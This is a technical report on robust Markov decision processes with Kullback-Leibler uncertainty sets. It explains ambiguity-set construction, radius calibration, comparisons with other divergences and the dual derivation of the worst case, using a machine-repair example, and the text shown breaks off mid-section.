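# Robust Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler uncertainty sets: how the worst-case environment is defined, computed and estimated

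## Background: choosing actions when the transition model may be wrong

A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated decisions in a system that responds partly by chance. Operations researchers began using MDPs around 1950 for problems such as managing inventories, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards, now uses the same model. The standard theory assumes that the decision maker knows the probability of every outcome. In a robust MDP, the decision maker knows only that the true probabilities lie in a set around a reference model, called the nominal model, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, is often used to decide which models belong in the set.

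### The ordinary problem

Suppose a machine is either running or broken. A running machine earns its owner $100 per period and has a 10 percent chance of breaking before the next period. The owner can repair a broken machine for $40, which fails 20 percent of the time, or replace it for $100, which always works. Bertuccelli and How (2008), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes Using Sigma Point Sampling*, studied a version in which the owner can also pay for maintenance. The costs and probabilities here are illustrative, not theirs.

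The states of this MDP are "running" and "broken", and its actions include "repair" and "replace". Taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives a reward $r(s,a)$, which is negative if it is a cost, and leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind fixes one action for each state, but a policy may also randomise or depend on past states and actions.

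A policy $\pi$ produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and its usual score is the discounted return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Rewards far in the future count for little, so what matters is roughly the first $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, called the effective horizon, which is ten steps when $\gamma = 0.9$. The value function $V^{\pi}_P(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ under $\pi$ when the transition probabilities are $P$.

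The best achievable values $V^*$ satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big\}.$$

The value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads. For the machine, with $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives two equations:

$$V(\text{run}) = 100 + 0.9\,[\,0.9\,V(\text{run}) + 0.1\,V(\text{broken})\,]$$

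$$V(\text{broken}) = \max\{\, -40 + 0.9\,[\,0.8\,V(\text{run}) + 0.2\,V(\text{broken})\,],\;\; -100 + 0.9\,V(\text{run}) \,\}$$

Their solution is about $862 for a running machine and $708 for a broken one, and the owner should repair.

Larger problems need an algorithm. One can start from any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the standard proof that this works, which shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The same argument shows that a single policy with one fixed action per state is optimal from every starting state, but this second result fails for a general set of models.

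### How an optimal policy goes wrong

Suppose repairs actually fail half the time. An owner who keeps repairing then gets $584 from a broken machine, while replacing it would have brought $651. Repairing was optimal under the model, but it earns about 10 percent less than replacement at the actual failure rate.

Long horizons make this worse, because a model's errors affect every step. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability at each state and action. Two states can differ in value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so one step's error shifts the value by at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the discounted sum of these shifts is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 0.9, out of a largest possible return of 10. For $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 99 out of 100, which guarantees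 almost nothing. The actual error is far smaller in many problems, but Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, called estimation error a limiting factor in applying MDPs. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, complained that practitioners routinely planned as if their estimates were exact.

A model may be wrong for two quite different reasons. One is limited data. An owner who has seen ten repairs, two of which failed, will estimate a failure rate of 0.2. If the true rate were 0.5, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of two or fewer failures in ten, so ten repairs do not safely rule out a rate of 0.5. More records would resolve this uncertainty.

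The other is that the policy may be used in a different environment from the one that produced the data. Bertuccelli and How give the example of a technician who is new to the job. Data from a thousand repairs by the old technician give a precise estimate of the old failure rate but little information about the new one. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, list the forms this takes in reinforcement learning: a simulator that differs from reality, an environment that changes over time, and deliberate interference by an opponent.

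An uncertainty set can represent estimation error or a change of environment, and the two are easy to confuse because the same mathematics covers both. A set should shrink as data accumulate if it represents estimation error, but not necessarily if it represents a change of environment. Much of the recent learning theory involves both. In the setting of Wang and colleagues, for instance, the set has a fixed size and is centred on the true model of the training environment, which the learner has to estimate from samples.

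### The max-min objective

Write $\mathcal P$ for the ambiguity set, the set of transition models that the policy must guard against. The robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal P}\ \mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

For a fixed policy, the inner minimum is the policy's robust value, which is its expected return under its worst-case model. The outer maximum selects the policy with the highest robust value. In the broken-machine example, suppose the set contains every repair-failure probability from 0.2 to 0.5 and everything else is known.

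| Policy when broken | Value if repairs fail 20% of the time | Value if repairs fail 50% of the time | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | $708 | $584 | $584 |
| Replace | $651 | $651 | $651 |

The robust choice is to replace. If the nominal figure of 20 percent is correct, the owner gives up about 8 percent of the value for this protection.

Researchers often read the formula as a zero-sum game. The decision maker announces a policy, and an adversary, whom many call Nature, sees it and picks the transition model that gives it the lowest average return. The adversary is usually just a way of saying that a policy is scored by its worst case over the models. Within any one model, the decision maker still cares about the average return. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) describes this attitude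 as risk neutral but ambiguity averse. Iyengar took this sense of "ambiguity" from decision analysis, where it means that the probabilities themselves are unknown, whereas plain uncertainty means that the outcome is random but its probabilities are known.

If the true model lies in the uncertainty set, a policy's expected return is at least its robust value. There is no such guarantee if the true model lies outside the set. When the set is built from data and has a 95 percent chance of containing the true model, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) builds its sets this way, as confidence regions from an observed history.

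An obvious objection to max-min is that it gives an implausible model at the edge of the set as much weight as the nominal model at its centre. A Bayesian would put a probability distribution over models and average over them. Nilim and El Ghaoui argued on practical grounds that this requires a complete prior over the transition matrix, which people seldom have. That is a fair point, but the robust approach still requires someone to choose the set, and a careless choice gives a policy that is either unprotected against model error or needlessly conservative.

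Bertuccelli and How's experiment shows a robust policy becoming overly cautious as model uncertainty grows. They treated the repair-failure probability as uncertain and gradually widened the range of models. The guaranteed profit fell, and at 0.65 on their scale of 0 to 1, the robust policy switched abruptly from paying for maintenance to doing without it. They also tried to find the worst case by drawing models at random. Although only one probability was unknown, 1,200 draws still left a clear gap from the worst case, while five well-chosen models were enough to find it.

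### Kullback-Leibler divergence

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over outcomes drawn from $p$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if some outcome has positive probability under $p$ but zero probability under $q$.

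For the machine, let $q$ be the nominal outcome of a repair (failure 0.2, success 0.8) and $p$ the pessimistic one (0.5 and 0.5). Then

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.8} \approx 0.458 - 0.235 = 0.223.$$

Swapping the two gives $D(q\,\|\,p) \approx 0.193$. The order matters, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

The KL divergence is appealing in large part because it has a statistical meaning. If repairs follow $p$, each one adds on average 0.223 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of $p$ over $q$. Ten repairs add about 2.2 on average, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about nine to one. It therefore takes many observations to distinguish the nominal model from one at a small KL divergence from it. Nilim and El Ghaoui made a related argument against the older practice of giving each transition probability its own interval, which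 they thought represented statistical error poorly and led to overcautious policies.

Repair stays the better choice until its failure probability reaches about 0.36, and raising the probability to that level from 0.2 takes a KL divergence of about 0.07. The robust owner therefore repairs if the adversary is limited to a smaller divergence and replaces if it is allowed a larger one.

### How the subject developed

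Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, gave the max-min formulation and a policy-iteration algorithm for it, alongside a Bayesian version. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described each row of probabilities by linear inequalities. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, trace other roots to models with interval-valued probabilities in artificial intelligence and software verification. Nilim and El Ghaoui introduced KL uncertainty sets in a 2003 conference paper and a 2005 journal article, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, presenting them as statistically accurate and easy to compute with. Iyengar, working independently on the same problem, also published in 2005. He credited Nilim and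 El Ghaoui with the first efficient methods for such sets, but objected that their early report had not shown that its recursion gave the true robust value. His own proof relied on "rectangularity", the condition that the adversary's choice in one place does not restrict its choices elsewhere. In these papers the planner knew the set. Robust reinforcement learning, which has grown quickly in recent years, studies the case where the planner must learn the set's centre from samples. Wang and colleagues compare their results with eight earlier papers on the KL case alone. Applications include medical decisions, hospital operations and energy systems.

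The max-min formula does not specify the uncertainty set or how to solve the problem. The next section discusses which models should count as near the nominal one. The report then covers the adversary's problem at a single state and action, and how a search over distributions reduces to a search for one number. A variant penalizes the adversary for divergence instead of capping it, which leads to a discussion of how robustness relates to risk aversion. Next come the conditions under which one-step worst cases combine into a solution of the whole problem, and how long the computation takes when they do. The remaining sections drop the assumption that the nominal model is known. They cover how sampling distorts the estimated worst case, how many samples are enough, what changes when the data are old logs or come from live interaction, and how well neural-network approximations of the adversary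 perform in tests. The conclusion discusses the main difficulty and what the guarantees cover.

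## The ambiguity set: which transition models count as near

A transition model has one row of probabilities for each state and action, giving the distribution of the next state. To build an ambiguity set, a modeller usually chooses a nominal row, a measure of divergence and a radius $\delta$, then admits every row whose divergence from the nominal one is at most $\delta$. Changing either the measure or the radius can change which policy is best.

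### The KL ball around one row

Write $q$ for the nominal row at state $s$ and action $a$. The KL ball around it is

$$\mathcal P_{s,a} = \Big\{\, p \;:\; D(p\,\|\,q) \le \delta \,\Big\}.$$

A full transition model belongs to the ambiguity set if each of its rows lies in its own ball. In the machine example, repair has a nominal failure probability of 20 percent, and a radius of 0.1 admits every failure probability from 4.6 to 39.5 percent. Replacement becomes better than repair at about 36 percent, so an owner who adopts this radius replaces broken machines.

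The ball is convex. Because $t\log t$ is convex, the divergence of a mixture of two rows is at most the same mixture of their divergences, so any mixture of two admissible rows is also admissible. This helps computation because any local minimum of an expected value over a convex set is also a global minimum.

If the nominal model gives an outcome zero probability, so does every row in the ball, whatever the radius, because any positive probability would make the divergence infinite. A row in the ball may, however, omit an outcome that the nominal model allows. Dropping an outcome of nominal probability $q(x)$ and scaling up the rest gives a divergence of $-\log(1-q(x))$, so at $\delta = 0.1$ the ball includes rows that omit an outcome with a nominal probability of up to 9.5 percent.

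The balls also stop growing once the radius $\delta$ is large enough. A distribution that puts all its probability on a single outcome $x$ has KL divergence $\log(1/q(x))$ from the nominal row $q$, which is $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ for a failed repair. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest positive probability anywhere in the nominal model. Once $\delta$ reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, each ball contains every distribution over the outcomes its nominal row allows. Wang and colleagues prove that the robust problem then reduces to planning for the worst possible path.

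### The reversed ball and the likelihood of the data

Swapping the arguments gives a different set, $\{p : D(q\,\|\,p)\le\delta\}$. For the repair, a radius of 0.1 then allows failure probabilities from 6.5 to 41 percent, nearly the same range as before. The two sets differ mainly in how they treat outcomes with a nominal probability of zero.

Suppose a technician could wreck the machine, and the nominal row gives this no probability at all. The term $q(x)\log(q(x)/p(x))$ is zero when $q(x)=0$, so wrecking adds nothing to the divergence directly. The cost comes only from taking probability away from the other outcomes. If wrecking gets probability $m$ and the others shrink by the factor $1-m$, then

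$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{(1-m)\,q(x)} = -\log(1-m),$$

which is at most $\delta$ as long as $m \le 1-e^{-\delta}$. At $\delta=0.1$ the reversed ball admits a wrecking probability of up to 9.5 percent, while the KL ball keeps it at zero. On the other hand, no row in the reversed ball can omit an outcome to which $q$ gives positive probability, because $\log(q(x)/0)$ is infinite.

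Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, call these two behaviours "popping" and "suppressing" an outcome. They tried several sets on a small electricity-planning problem with six scenarios. In one run, the data contained one observation of each scenario except the most expensive, which had none. At the radius for 95 percent confidence, the worst case in the reversed ball gave that unseen scenario a probability of 63 percent. With only five observations it is hard to call this wrong, but it let an unobserved scenario dominate the plan.

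Terminology varies between papers, so a reader comparing results has to check the order of the arguments in each one. Love and Bayraksan call $D(q\|p)$ the Burg entropy and note that several other papers call it the KL divergence. Nilim and El Ghaoui call the KL ball a "relative entropy" model and the reversed ball a "likelihood" model.

Nilim and El Ghaoui's name for the reversed ball reflects where it comes from. Suppose someone has recorded $N$ transitions from one state under one action, and a fraction $f(x)$ of them led to $x$. The log-likelihood of a candidate row $p$ is $N\sum_x f(x)\log p(x)$, which is largest at $p=f$. The shortfall of any other row is

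$$N\sum_x f(x)\log f(x) - N\sum_x f(x)\log p(x) = N\,D(f\,\|\,p).$$

The reversed ball of radius $\delta$ around the observed frequencies therefore contains exactly the rows whose likelihood is at least $e^{-N\delta}$ times the maximum. The KL ball has no such exact interpretation in terms of likelihood.

Nilim and El Ghaoui start with a likelihood region for the whole transition matrix and project it onto each row. The projection gives every row the allowance meant for the entire matrix, so the rows together can deviate much further than the original region permits. They also derive the region assuming that the matrix stays fixed over time, but solve a problem in which the adversary may change it at every step. Both changes make the solution more conservative and the problem easier to solve.

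A modeller can include prior knowledge by using a maximum a posteriori set. If the prior over the row is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors with one parameter $\alpha(x)$ per outcome, it acts like $\alpha(x)-1$ extra observations of outcome $x$. The set is then the reversed ball around the adjusted frequencies. With 100 real observations and one extra for each of three outcomes, an outcome that never occurred has probability 1/103 at the centre of the set. A modeller can also centre the KL ball on the adjusted frequencies, so that it includes rows that give the unseen outcome positive probability.

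### The radius as a confidence region

When the set stands for estimation error, statistics supplies a radius. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, work with a family of divergences of the form $\sum_x q(x)\,\phi(p(x)/q(x))$, where $\phi$ is convex and $\phi(1)=0$. The choice $\phi(t)=t\log t-t+1$ gives the KL ball, and $\phi(t)=-\log t+t-1$ gives the reversed one. If $\phi$ is smooth near 1, then as $N$ grows the scaled divergence between the true row and the observed frequencies approaches a chi-square distribution. For a row with $m$ possible outcomes this suggests the radius

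$$\delta = \frac{\phi''(1)}{2N}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\alpha},$$

where $\chi^2_{m-1,1-\alpha}$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. Both orders of the KL divergence have $\phi''(1)=1$, so they share a radius.

With three outcomes, 100 samples and 95 percent confidence, the quantile is 5.99 and $\delta$ is about 0.03. The reversed ball then contains every row that makes the data at least one-twentieth as likely as the best-fitting row does. With 1,000 samples, the radius falls to 0.003. It grows with the number of outcomes, reaching 0.09 for eleven possible next states and 100 samples. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that describing the row with fewer parameters reduces the degrees of freedom and so gives a smaller set at the same confidence.

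The confidence level in this formula applies to a single row. In a problem with 100 state-action pairs, balls with 95 percent confidence each will miss about five true rows on average. A simple correction is to require 99.95 percent confidence for each row, which gives at least 95 percent confidence that every ball contains its true row. With three outcomes and 100 samples per row, this correction raises the radius from 0.03 to 0.076.

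The formula is also only approximate. Ben-Tal and colleagues give a correction that matches the mean and variance more closely in small samples, and Nilim and El Ghaoui suggest resampling the data instead. Neither method helps when the sample has missed a possible outcome, because the true row is then infinitely far from the raw frequencies and no KL ball around them can contain it. An outcome with a probability of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100 samples.

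### A radius for a changed environment

A radius that allows for a change of environment should stay fixed as data accumulate, whereas a confidence radius shrinks. Suppose the owner has a thousand records of the old technician's repairs, 20 percent of them failures. The 95 percent confidence radius is 0.0019, and the KL ball includes failure rates only up to about 22.5 percent. If the new technician fails half the time, the "robust" policy still repairs, and every further record of the old technician's work makes the ball smaller.

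The opposite mistake is to keep a fixed radius when the only problem is limited data. At $\delta=0.1$, the owner keeps replacing machines even after there are enough records, a thousand, to show that repair is better. With only ten records, 95 percent confidence requires a radius of 0.19, so 0.1 is too small.

Often both problems are present. A ball of radius $\delta$ around an estimated row need not contain the ball of radius $\delta$ around the true one, so it may leave out shifts that the modeller meant to cover. When the data do not determine the nominal row precisely, Ben-Tal and colleagues suggest requiring the guarantee to hold for every centre in a set around the estimate. This is safer than using a single ball and more conservative. The alternative is to collect enough samples that the error in the centre hardly matters.

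An allowance for shift can be sized by how many transitions might pass before anyone noticed the change. At divergence $\delta$, it takes about $3/\delta$ observations to reach a likelihood ratio of twenty to one against the nominal row, or 30 when $\delta=0.1$. This guide is useful for slow drift but is little help with a simulator that was wrong from the start.

Knowledge of the application is hard to convert into a KL radius. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) gives the example of a planner who can bound the gap between the simulated and true Poisson rates of customer demand but has no clear way to turn that bound into a radius. Suppose the simulator uses a mean demand of 10 units per period and the true mean may be 12. The divergence of the second Poisson distribution from the first is $12\log 1.2 - 2 \approx 0.19$, so a ball of that radius includes the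 Poisson distribution with mean 12. The chance of demand reaching 18 units is 1.4 percent in the simulator and 6.3 percent at a mean of 12, but it is 13 percent under some distributions in the ball, so the planner also guards against shifts that the known facts exclude.

The same paper proposes building the set from a few plausible models, such as one for each demand regime, and including their mixtures. The set is then as wide as the differences among those models. This seems the better option when someone can write down the alternatives.

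### Choosing the radius by its results

A confidence level describes where the true model is likely to lie, but the machine's owner cares about money. In *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021) tested how much these two concerns can differ. They used a well-known economics problem in which a manager decides each month whether to maintain a bus or replace its engine, with uncertainty about how far the bus will travel. They had 4,292 monthly observations of 37 buses. For each mileage level, they built a KL ball of distributions over the mileage increases that appear in the data, with a radius based on an average of 55 observations per level.

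In the data, a bus travelled 10,000 miles or more in 1.2 percent of months. In the worst case at 95 percent confidence, the share was 2.5 percent, or 3.2 percent with about half as many observations. When mileage followed the 95 percent worst case, the ordinary policy did about 14 percent worse than its own model predicted. But the policy built for 95 percent confidence beat the ordinary one only when actual mileage was at least as bad as the worst case at 50 percent confidence.

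Blesch and Eisenhauer then asked which confidence level a manager should pick before seeing any data. They took a grid of possible true distributions, drew 100 samples of 55 observations from each, computed a policy for each sample at a range of confidence levels, and simulated how the policies performed under the true distribution. The answer depended on the manager's criterion:

| Criterion | Best confidence level |
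|---|---|
| Highest performance under the least favourable true distribution | 0.36 |
| Smallest maximum regret against a manager who knows the truth | 0.10 |
| Highest average performance, with all distributions equally likely | 0 (the ordinary policy) |

Even under the most cautious criterion, the chosen level was far below 95 percent. With three outcomes and 55 observations, a level of 0.36 gives a radius of about 0.008, compared with 0.054 at 95 percent. One likely reason is that a single mileage distribution governed every state in the simulation, while the robust model let the adversary pick a different one for each state, so the set was already more pessimistic than its confidence level implied. The numbers are specific to one problem and cost structure, but the method can be applied to others and provides a strong reason not to adopt 95 percent out of habit.

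To get a confidence statement, a Bayesian can draw rows from the posterior distribution and set $\delta$ so that 95 percent of them fall inside the ball. For forecasting problems, *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a high quantile of the forecast error, uses this quantile as the radius, and then adjusts the radius to improve the resulting decisions. One penalty keeps the radius from growing unnecessarily, and another keeps it from collapsing to zero. The paper does not use KL balls around transition rows, but the idea applies to them. As is usual with validation, past errors give no information about a kind of shift that has not happened yet.

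*Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) fixes the confidence level and looks for the set that gives the highest guaranteed return. The ideal shape of the set depends on the robust values of the states, which in turn depend on the set, so the modeller cannot compute either one first.

### What other sets permit

Total variation distance is half the sum of $|p(x)-q(x)|$, or the share of probability that has to move to turn one row into the other. Chi-square divergence, in the form most common in this literature, is $\sum_x (p(x)-q(x))^2/q(x)$. A radius of 0.1 admits different transition models under each measure, so a fair comparison has to match the radii first. Each radius in the table is the smallest that admits a repair-failure probability of 50 percent, up from a nominal 20 percent. The table also shows how far the probability of a rarer outcome can rise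 within the same radius.

| Set | Radius | An outcome at 1% can reach | An outcome at 0% can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | 0.22 | 13% | 0% |
| Reversed KL ball | 0.19 | 21% | 18% |
| Chi-square | 0.56 | 8% | 0% |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 31% | 30% |

A total variation ball lets the adversary add the same amount of probability to any outcome, however rare. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) uses this to construct a hard learning problem. With two actions, the learner reaches a state with probability 1/30 in training, but with probability 16/30 in the worst case at radius 1/2. Of the four divergences, chi-square most tightly limits how much probability the adversary can add to rare outcomes, because it divides by the nominal probability.

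The sets also differ in how they treat good outcomes. As the radius grows, the chi-square worst case drops the lowest-cost scenarios one at a time, whereas the KL worst case keeps every scenario until the radius is large enough to put all the probability on the highest-cost one. In Love and Bayraksan's test with all six scenarios observed, the chi-square worst case at the 95 percent radius gave three scenarios zero probability, while the KL worst case gave all six at least 0.5 percent each.

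None of these measures takes account of how similar two outcomes are. A bus that travels 5,000 miles further than expected and one that travels 50,000 miles further count only as different outcomes, however far apart they are. Wasserstein distance includes this similarity by multiplying the amount of probability moved by the distance it moves. On the mileage scale, a radius of 0.1 intervals would allow moving 10 percent of the probability by one interval or 1 percent of it by ten. An outcome that never appeared in the data can gain probability if it lies close enough to one that did.

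Yang (2017), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adopted Wasserstein balls partly for this reason, although he placed them around a distribution over the model's parameters rather than around a transition row. He also derived a formula for how fast the optimal value falls as the radius grows, so a planner does not have to solve the problem again for every candidate radius. A Wasserstein set requires a distance between states, which is easy to define for mileage but rather arbitrary for states such as "running" and "broken".

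### When KL is a good choice

The KL ball suits problems in which the list of possible outcomes is reliable but their probabilities are not. It can be calibrated statistically, it is convex, and finding its worst case requires a search for only a single number. It also excludes any outcome to which the original model gives zero probability. This is often an advantage, because most zeros in a transition model mark impossible events, such as a bus's odometer running backwards or a robot jumping across a building. A reversed KL or total variation ball over the full state space would let the adversary send the robot directly to the worst state, unless the modeller first listed which moves can happen.

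Love and Bayraksan similarly recommend sets that cannot pop outcomes when all the scenarios come from observed data and theory offers little guidance, and sets that can pop them when experts have added scenarios nobody has yet observed. They would also avoid sets that can suppress outcomes when the data are of high quality. This counts against KL in the setting where its calibration works best, but the objection is minor in practice because the KL worst case suppresses no outcomes until the radius is very large.

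The support restriction is more serious when the danger is new. If no technician has ever wrecked a machine and the nominal model gives wrecking zero probability, a policy can be robust at any KL radius and still have no protection against it. The modeller can add the outcome to the nominal row by hand, but the guarantee then depends on an invented probability. At $\delta=0.1$, an invented probability of one in a thousand can rise to 3.7 percent, and one in a hundred to 8 percent.

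## The worst case for one state and action: from a search over distributions to one number

A planner who has chosen a nominal row and a radius still has to find the worst row in the ball. The ordinary Bellman equation averages the values of the possible next states under known probabilities. Its robust version uses the lowest average that any row in the ball can produce, so for each state and action the planner has to solve

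$$\min_{p}\ \sum_x p(x)\,V(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(p\,\|\,q)\le\delta,$$

where $q$ is the nominal row, $V(x)$ is the value of next state $x$, and $p$ ranges over probability distributions.

With 100 possible next states, finding the worst-case distribution means searching over 99 free probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui used convex duality to reduce this to a search for one number, however many next states there are. Iyengar's derivation differs in its details but is essentially equivalent.

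### An example small enough to solve directly

Take an action that normally succeeds 90 percent of the time. Success leads to a state worth 10 and failure to a state worth 0, so the nominal expected value is 9. Let $\delta=0.1$.

With only two outcomes, the adversary chooses a single failure probability $p$, and the expected value is $10(1-p)$. The adversary therefore raises $p$ until it uses up the whole radius:

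$$p\log\frac{p}{0.1}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.9}=0.1.$$

The left side is zero at $p=0.1$ and increases from there. Trial and error gives $p\approx0.257$, and the expected value falls from 9 to 7.43.

This method works because, with only two outcomes, the adversary can make things worse only by moving probability from the better outcome to the worse one. With three or more, many rows lie on the edge of the ball, and the adversary must choose how to divide the extra probability among the bad outcomes.

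### Deriving the dual

The standard approach is to replace the limit on divergence with a price. Let $\lambda\ge0$ be the price per unit of divergence, and let $\mu$ be a second multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one. The Lagrangian is

$$L(p,\lambda,\mu)=\sum_x p(x)V(x)+\lambda\Big(\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}-\delta\Big)-\mu\Big(\sum_x p(x)-1\Big).$$

Fix some $\lambda>0$ and set the derivative with respect to each $p(x)$ to zero:

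$$V(x)+\lambda\Big(\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}+1\Big)-\mu=0.$$

Solving for $p(x)$ gives $q(x)\,e^{-V(x)/\lambda}$ times a factor that is the same for every $x$. Since the probabilities must sum to one, that factor has to be $1/Z(\lambda)$, and the solution is

$$p_\lambda(x)=\frac{q(x)\,e^{-V(x)/\lambda}}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\sum_x q(x)\,e^{-V(x)/\lambda}=\mathbb E_q\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big].$$

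This operation, called exponential tilting, multiplies each nominal probability by a weight that decreases with the value of the outcome, then rescales the results to sum to one. The resulting probabilities are never negative, so the derivation needs no separate nonnegativity constraint.

The remaining step is to find the value of the Lagrangian at $p_\lambda$. Taking logarithms of the tilted distribution gives $\log(p_\lambda(x)/q(x))=-V(x)/\lambda-\log Z(\lambda)$. Averaging this under $p_\lambda$ gives

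$$D(p_\lambda\,\|\,q)=-\frac{\mathbb E_{p_\lambda}[V]}{\lambda}-\log Z(\lambda),$$

and therefore $\mathbb E_{p_\lambda}[V]+\lambda D(p_\lambda\|q)=-\lambda\log Z(\lambda)$. Subtracting $\lambda\delta$ gives the dual function

$$g(\lambda)=-\lambda\log\mathbb E_q\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\delta.$$

The dual problem is to maximise $g(\lambda)$ over $\lambda\ge0$, where $\lambda$ is the dual temperature. A small $\lambda$ corresponds to a harsh adversary. Some papers, such as *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026), optimise over the inverse of $\lambda$ instead, which reverses this relationship.

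### Why the dual gives the exact worst case

Setting derivatives to zero does not by itself prove that $p_\lambda$ is a minimiser. A short identity does. For every row $p$ with finite divergence from $q$,

$$\mathbb E_p[V]+\lambda D(p\,\|\,q)=-\lambda\log Z(\lambda)+\lambda D(p\,\|\,p_\lambda),$$

which follows from writing out $D(p\|p_\lambda)$ and collecting terms. The last term is zero when $p=p_\lambda$ and positive otherwise, so $p_\lambda$ is the only minimiser of the left side.

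Any row $p$ in the ball satisfies $D(p\|q)\le\delta$, so the identity also gives $\mathbb E_p[V]\ge g(\lambda)$ for every positive $\lambda$. The dual function therefore never exceeds the worst-case expected value.

The lower bound $g(\lambda)$ equals the worst-case expected value at a temperature $\lambda$ where $D(p_\lambda\|q) = \delta$. At that temperature, $p_\lambda$ lies in the ball and its expected value is $g(\lambda)$, so no row in the ball can do worse. There is exactly one such $\lambda$ if the values are not all equal and the radius is below a threshold discussed later, because $D(p_\lambda\|q)$ is near zero when $\lambda$ is very large and rises steadily as $\lambda$ falls. Kim and Sreenath show that the derivative of this divergence with respect to $1/\lambda$ is $1/\lambda$ times the variance of $V$ under $p_\lambda$.

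The same conclusion follows from Slater's condition. A convex problem has equal primal and dual values if some feasible point satisfies the inequality constraints strictly. The nominal row has zero divergence from itself, so it meets this condition whenever $\delta>0$. If $\delta=0$, the ball contains only $q$, and the dual objective approaches the nominal average as $\lambda\to\infty$ without reaching it, unless all the values are equal.

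Hu and Hong (2013) prove in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* that strong duality also holds for continuous and unbounded distributions. They maximise an expected cost, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. Their proof requires $\mathbb E_q[e^{-V/\lambda}]$ to be finite for some $\lambda$, which means that very bad outcomes must be rare enough. If losses have a heavy tail, as they often do in finance, the worst-case expected loss is infinite however small the radius. Hu and Hong show that total variation and Hellinger balls have the same defect. In an MDP with bounded rewards and a discount factor below one, the worst case is always finite because the values are bounded.

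### Checking the example

The table gives the dual function at several temperatures for the two-outcome example, along with the tilted distribution at each one.

| Temperature $\lambda$ | Tilted failure probability | Divergence from nominal | Expected value under the tilt | Dual value $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 8.45 | 6.74 |
| 10 | 0.232 | 0.073 | 7.68 | 7.41 |
| 8.81 | 0.257 | 0.100 | 7.43 | 7.43 |
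| 8 | 0.279 | 0.127 | 7.21 | 7.42 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.408 | 5.49 | 7.03 |
| 2 | 0.943 | 1.958 | 0.57 | 4.29 |

At $\lambda=8.81$, the weight on success is $e^{-10/8.81}\approx0.321$, so $Z=0.1+0.9\times0.321\approx0.389$. The tilted failure probability, $0.1/0.389\approx0.257$, and the dual value, $8.81\times0.943-0.881\approx7.43$, both match the direct solution.

The expected value under the tilt is lower still at $\lambda=8$, but that distribution has a divergence of 0.127 and lies outside the ball. At $\lambda=10$, the tilted distribution is inside the ball, with a divergence smaller than the radius. The two value columns at $\lambda=10$ therefore show that the lowest expected value the adversary can reach is between 7.41 and 7.68.

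The dual function is flat near its maximum. Kim and Sreenath point out that the error in the dual value grows quadratically with the error in the temperature, so using $\lambda=8$ instead of 8.81 changes the value by only 0.01. A planner can therefore use a rough temperature, and the dual value is still a valid lower bound.

### What the temperature does

Tilting changes the odds between two outcomes by a factor that depends only on the difference in their values:

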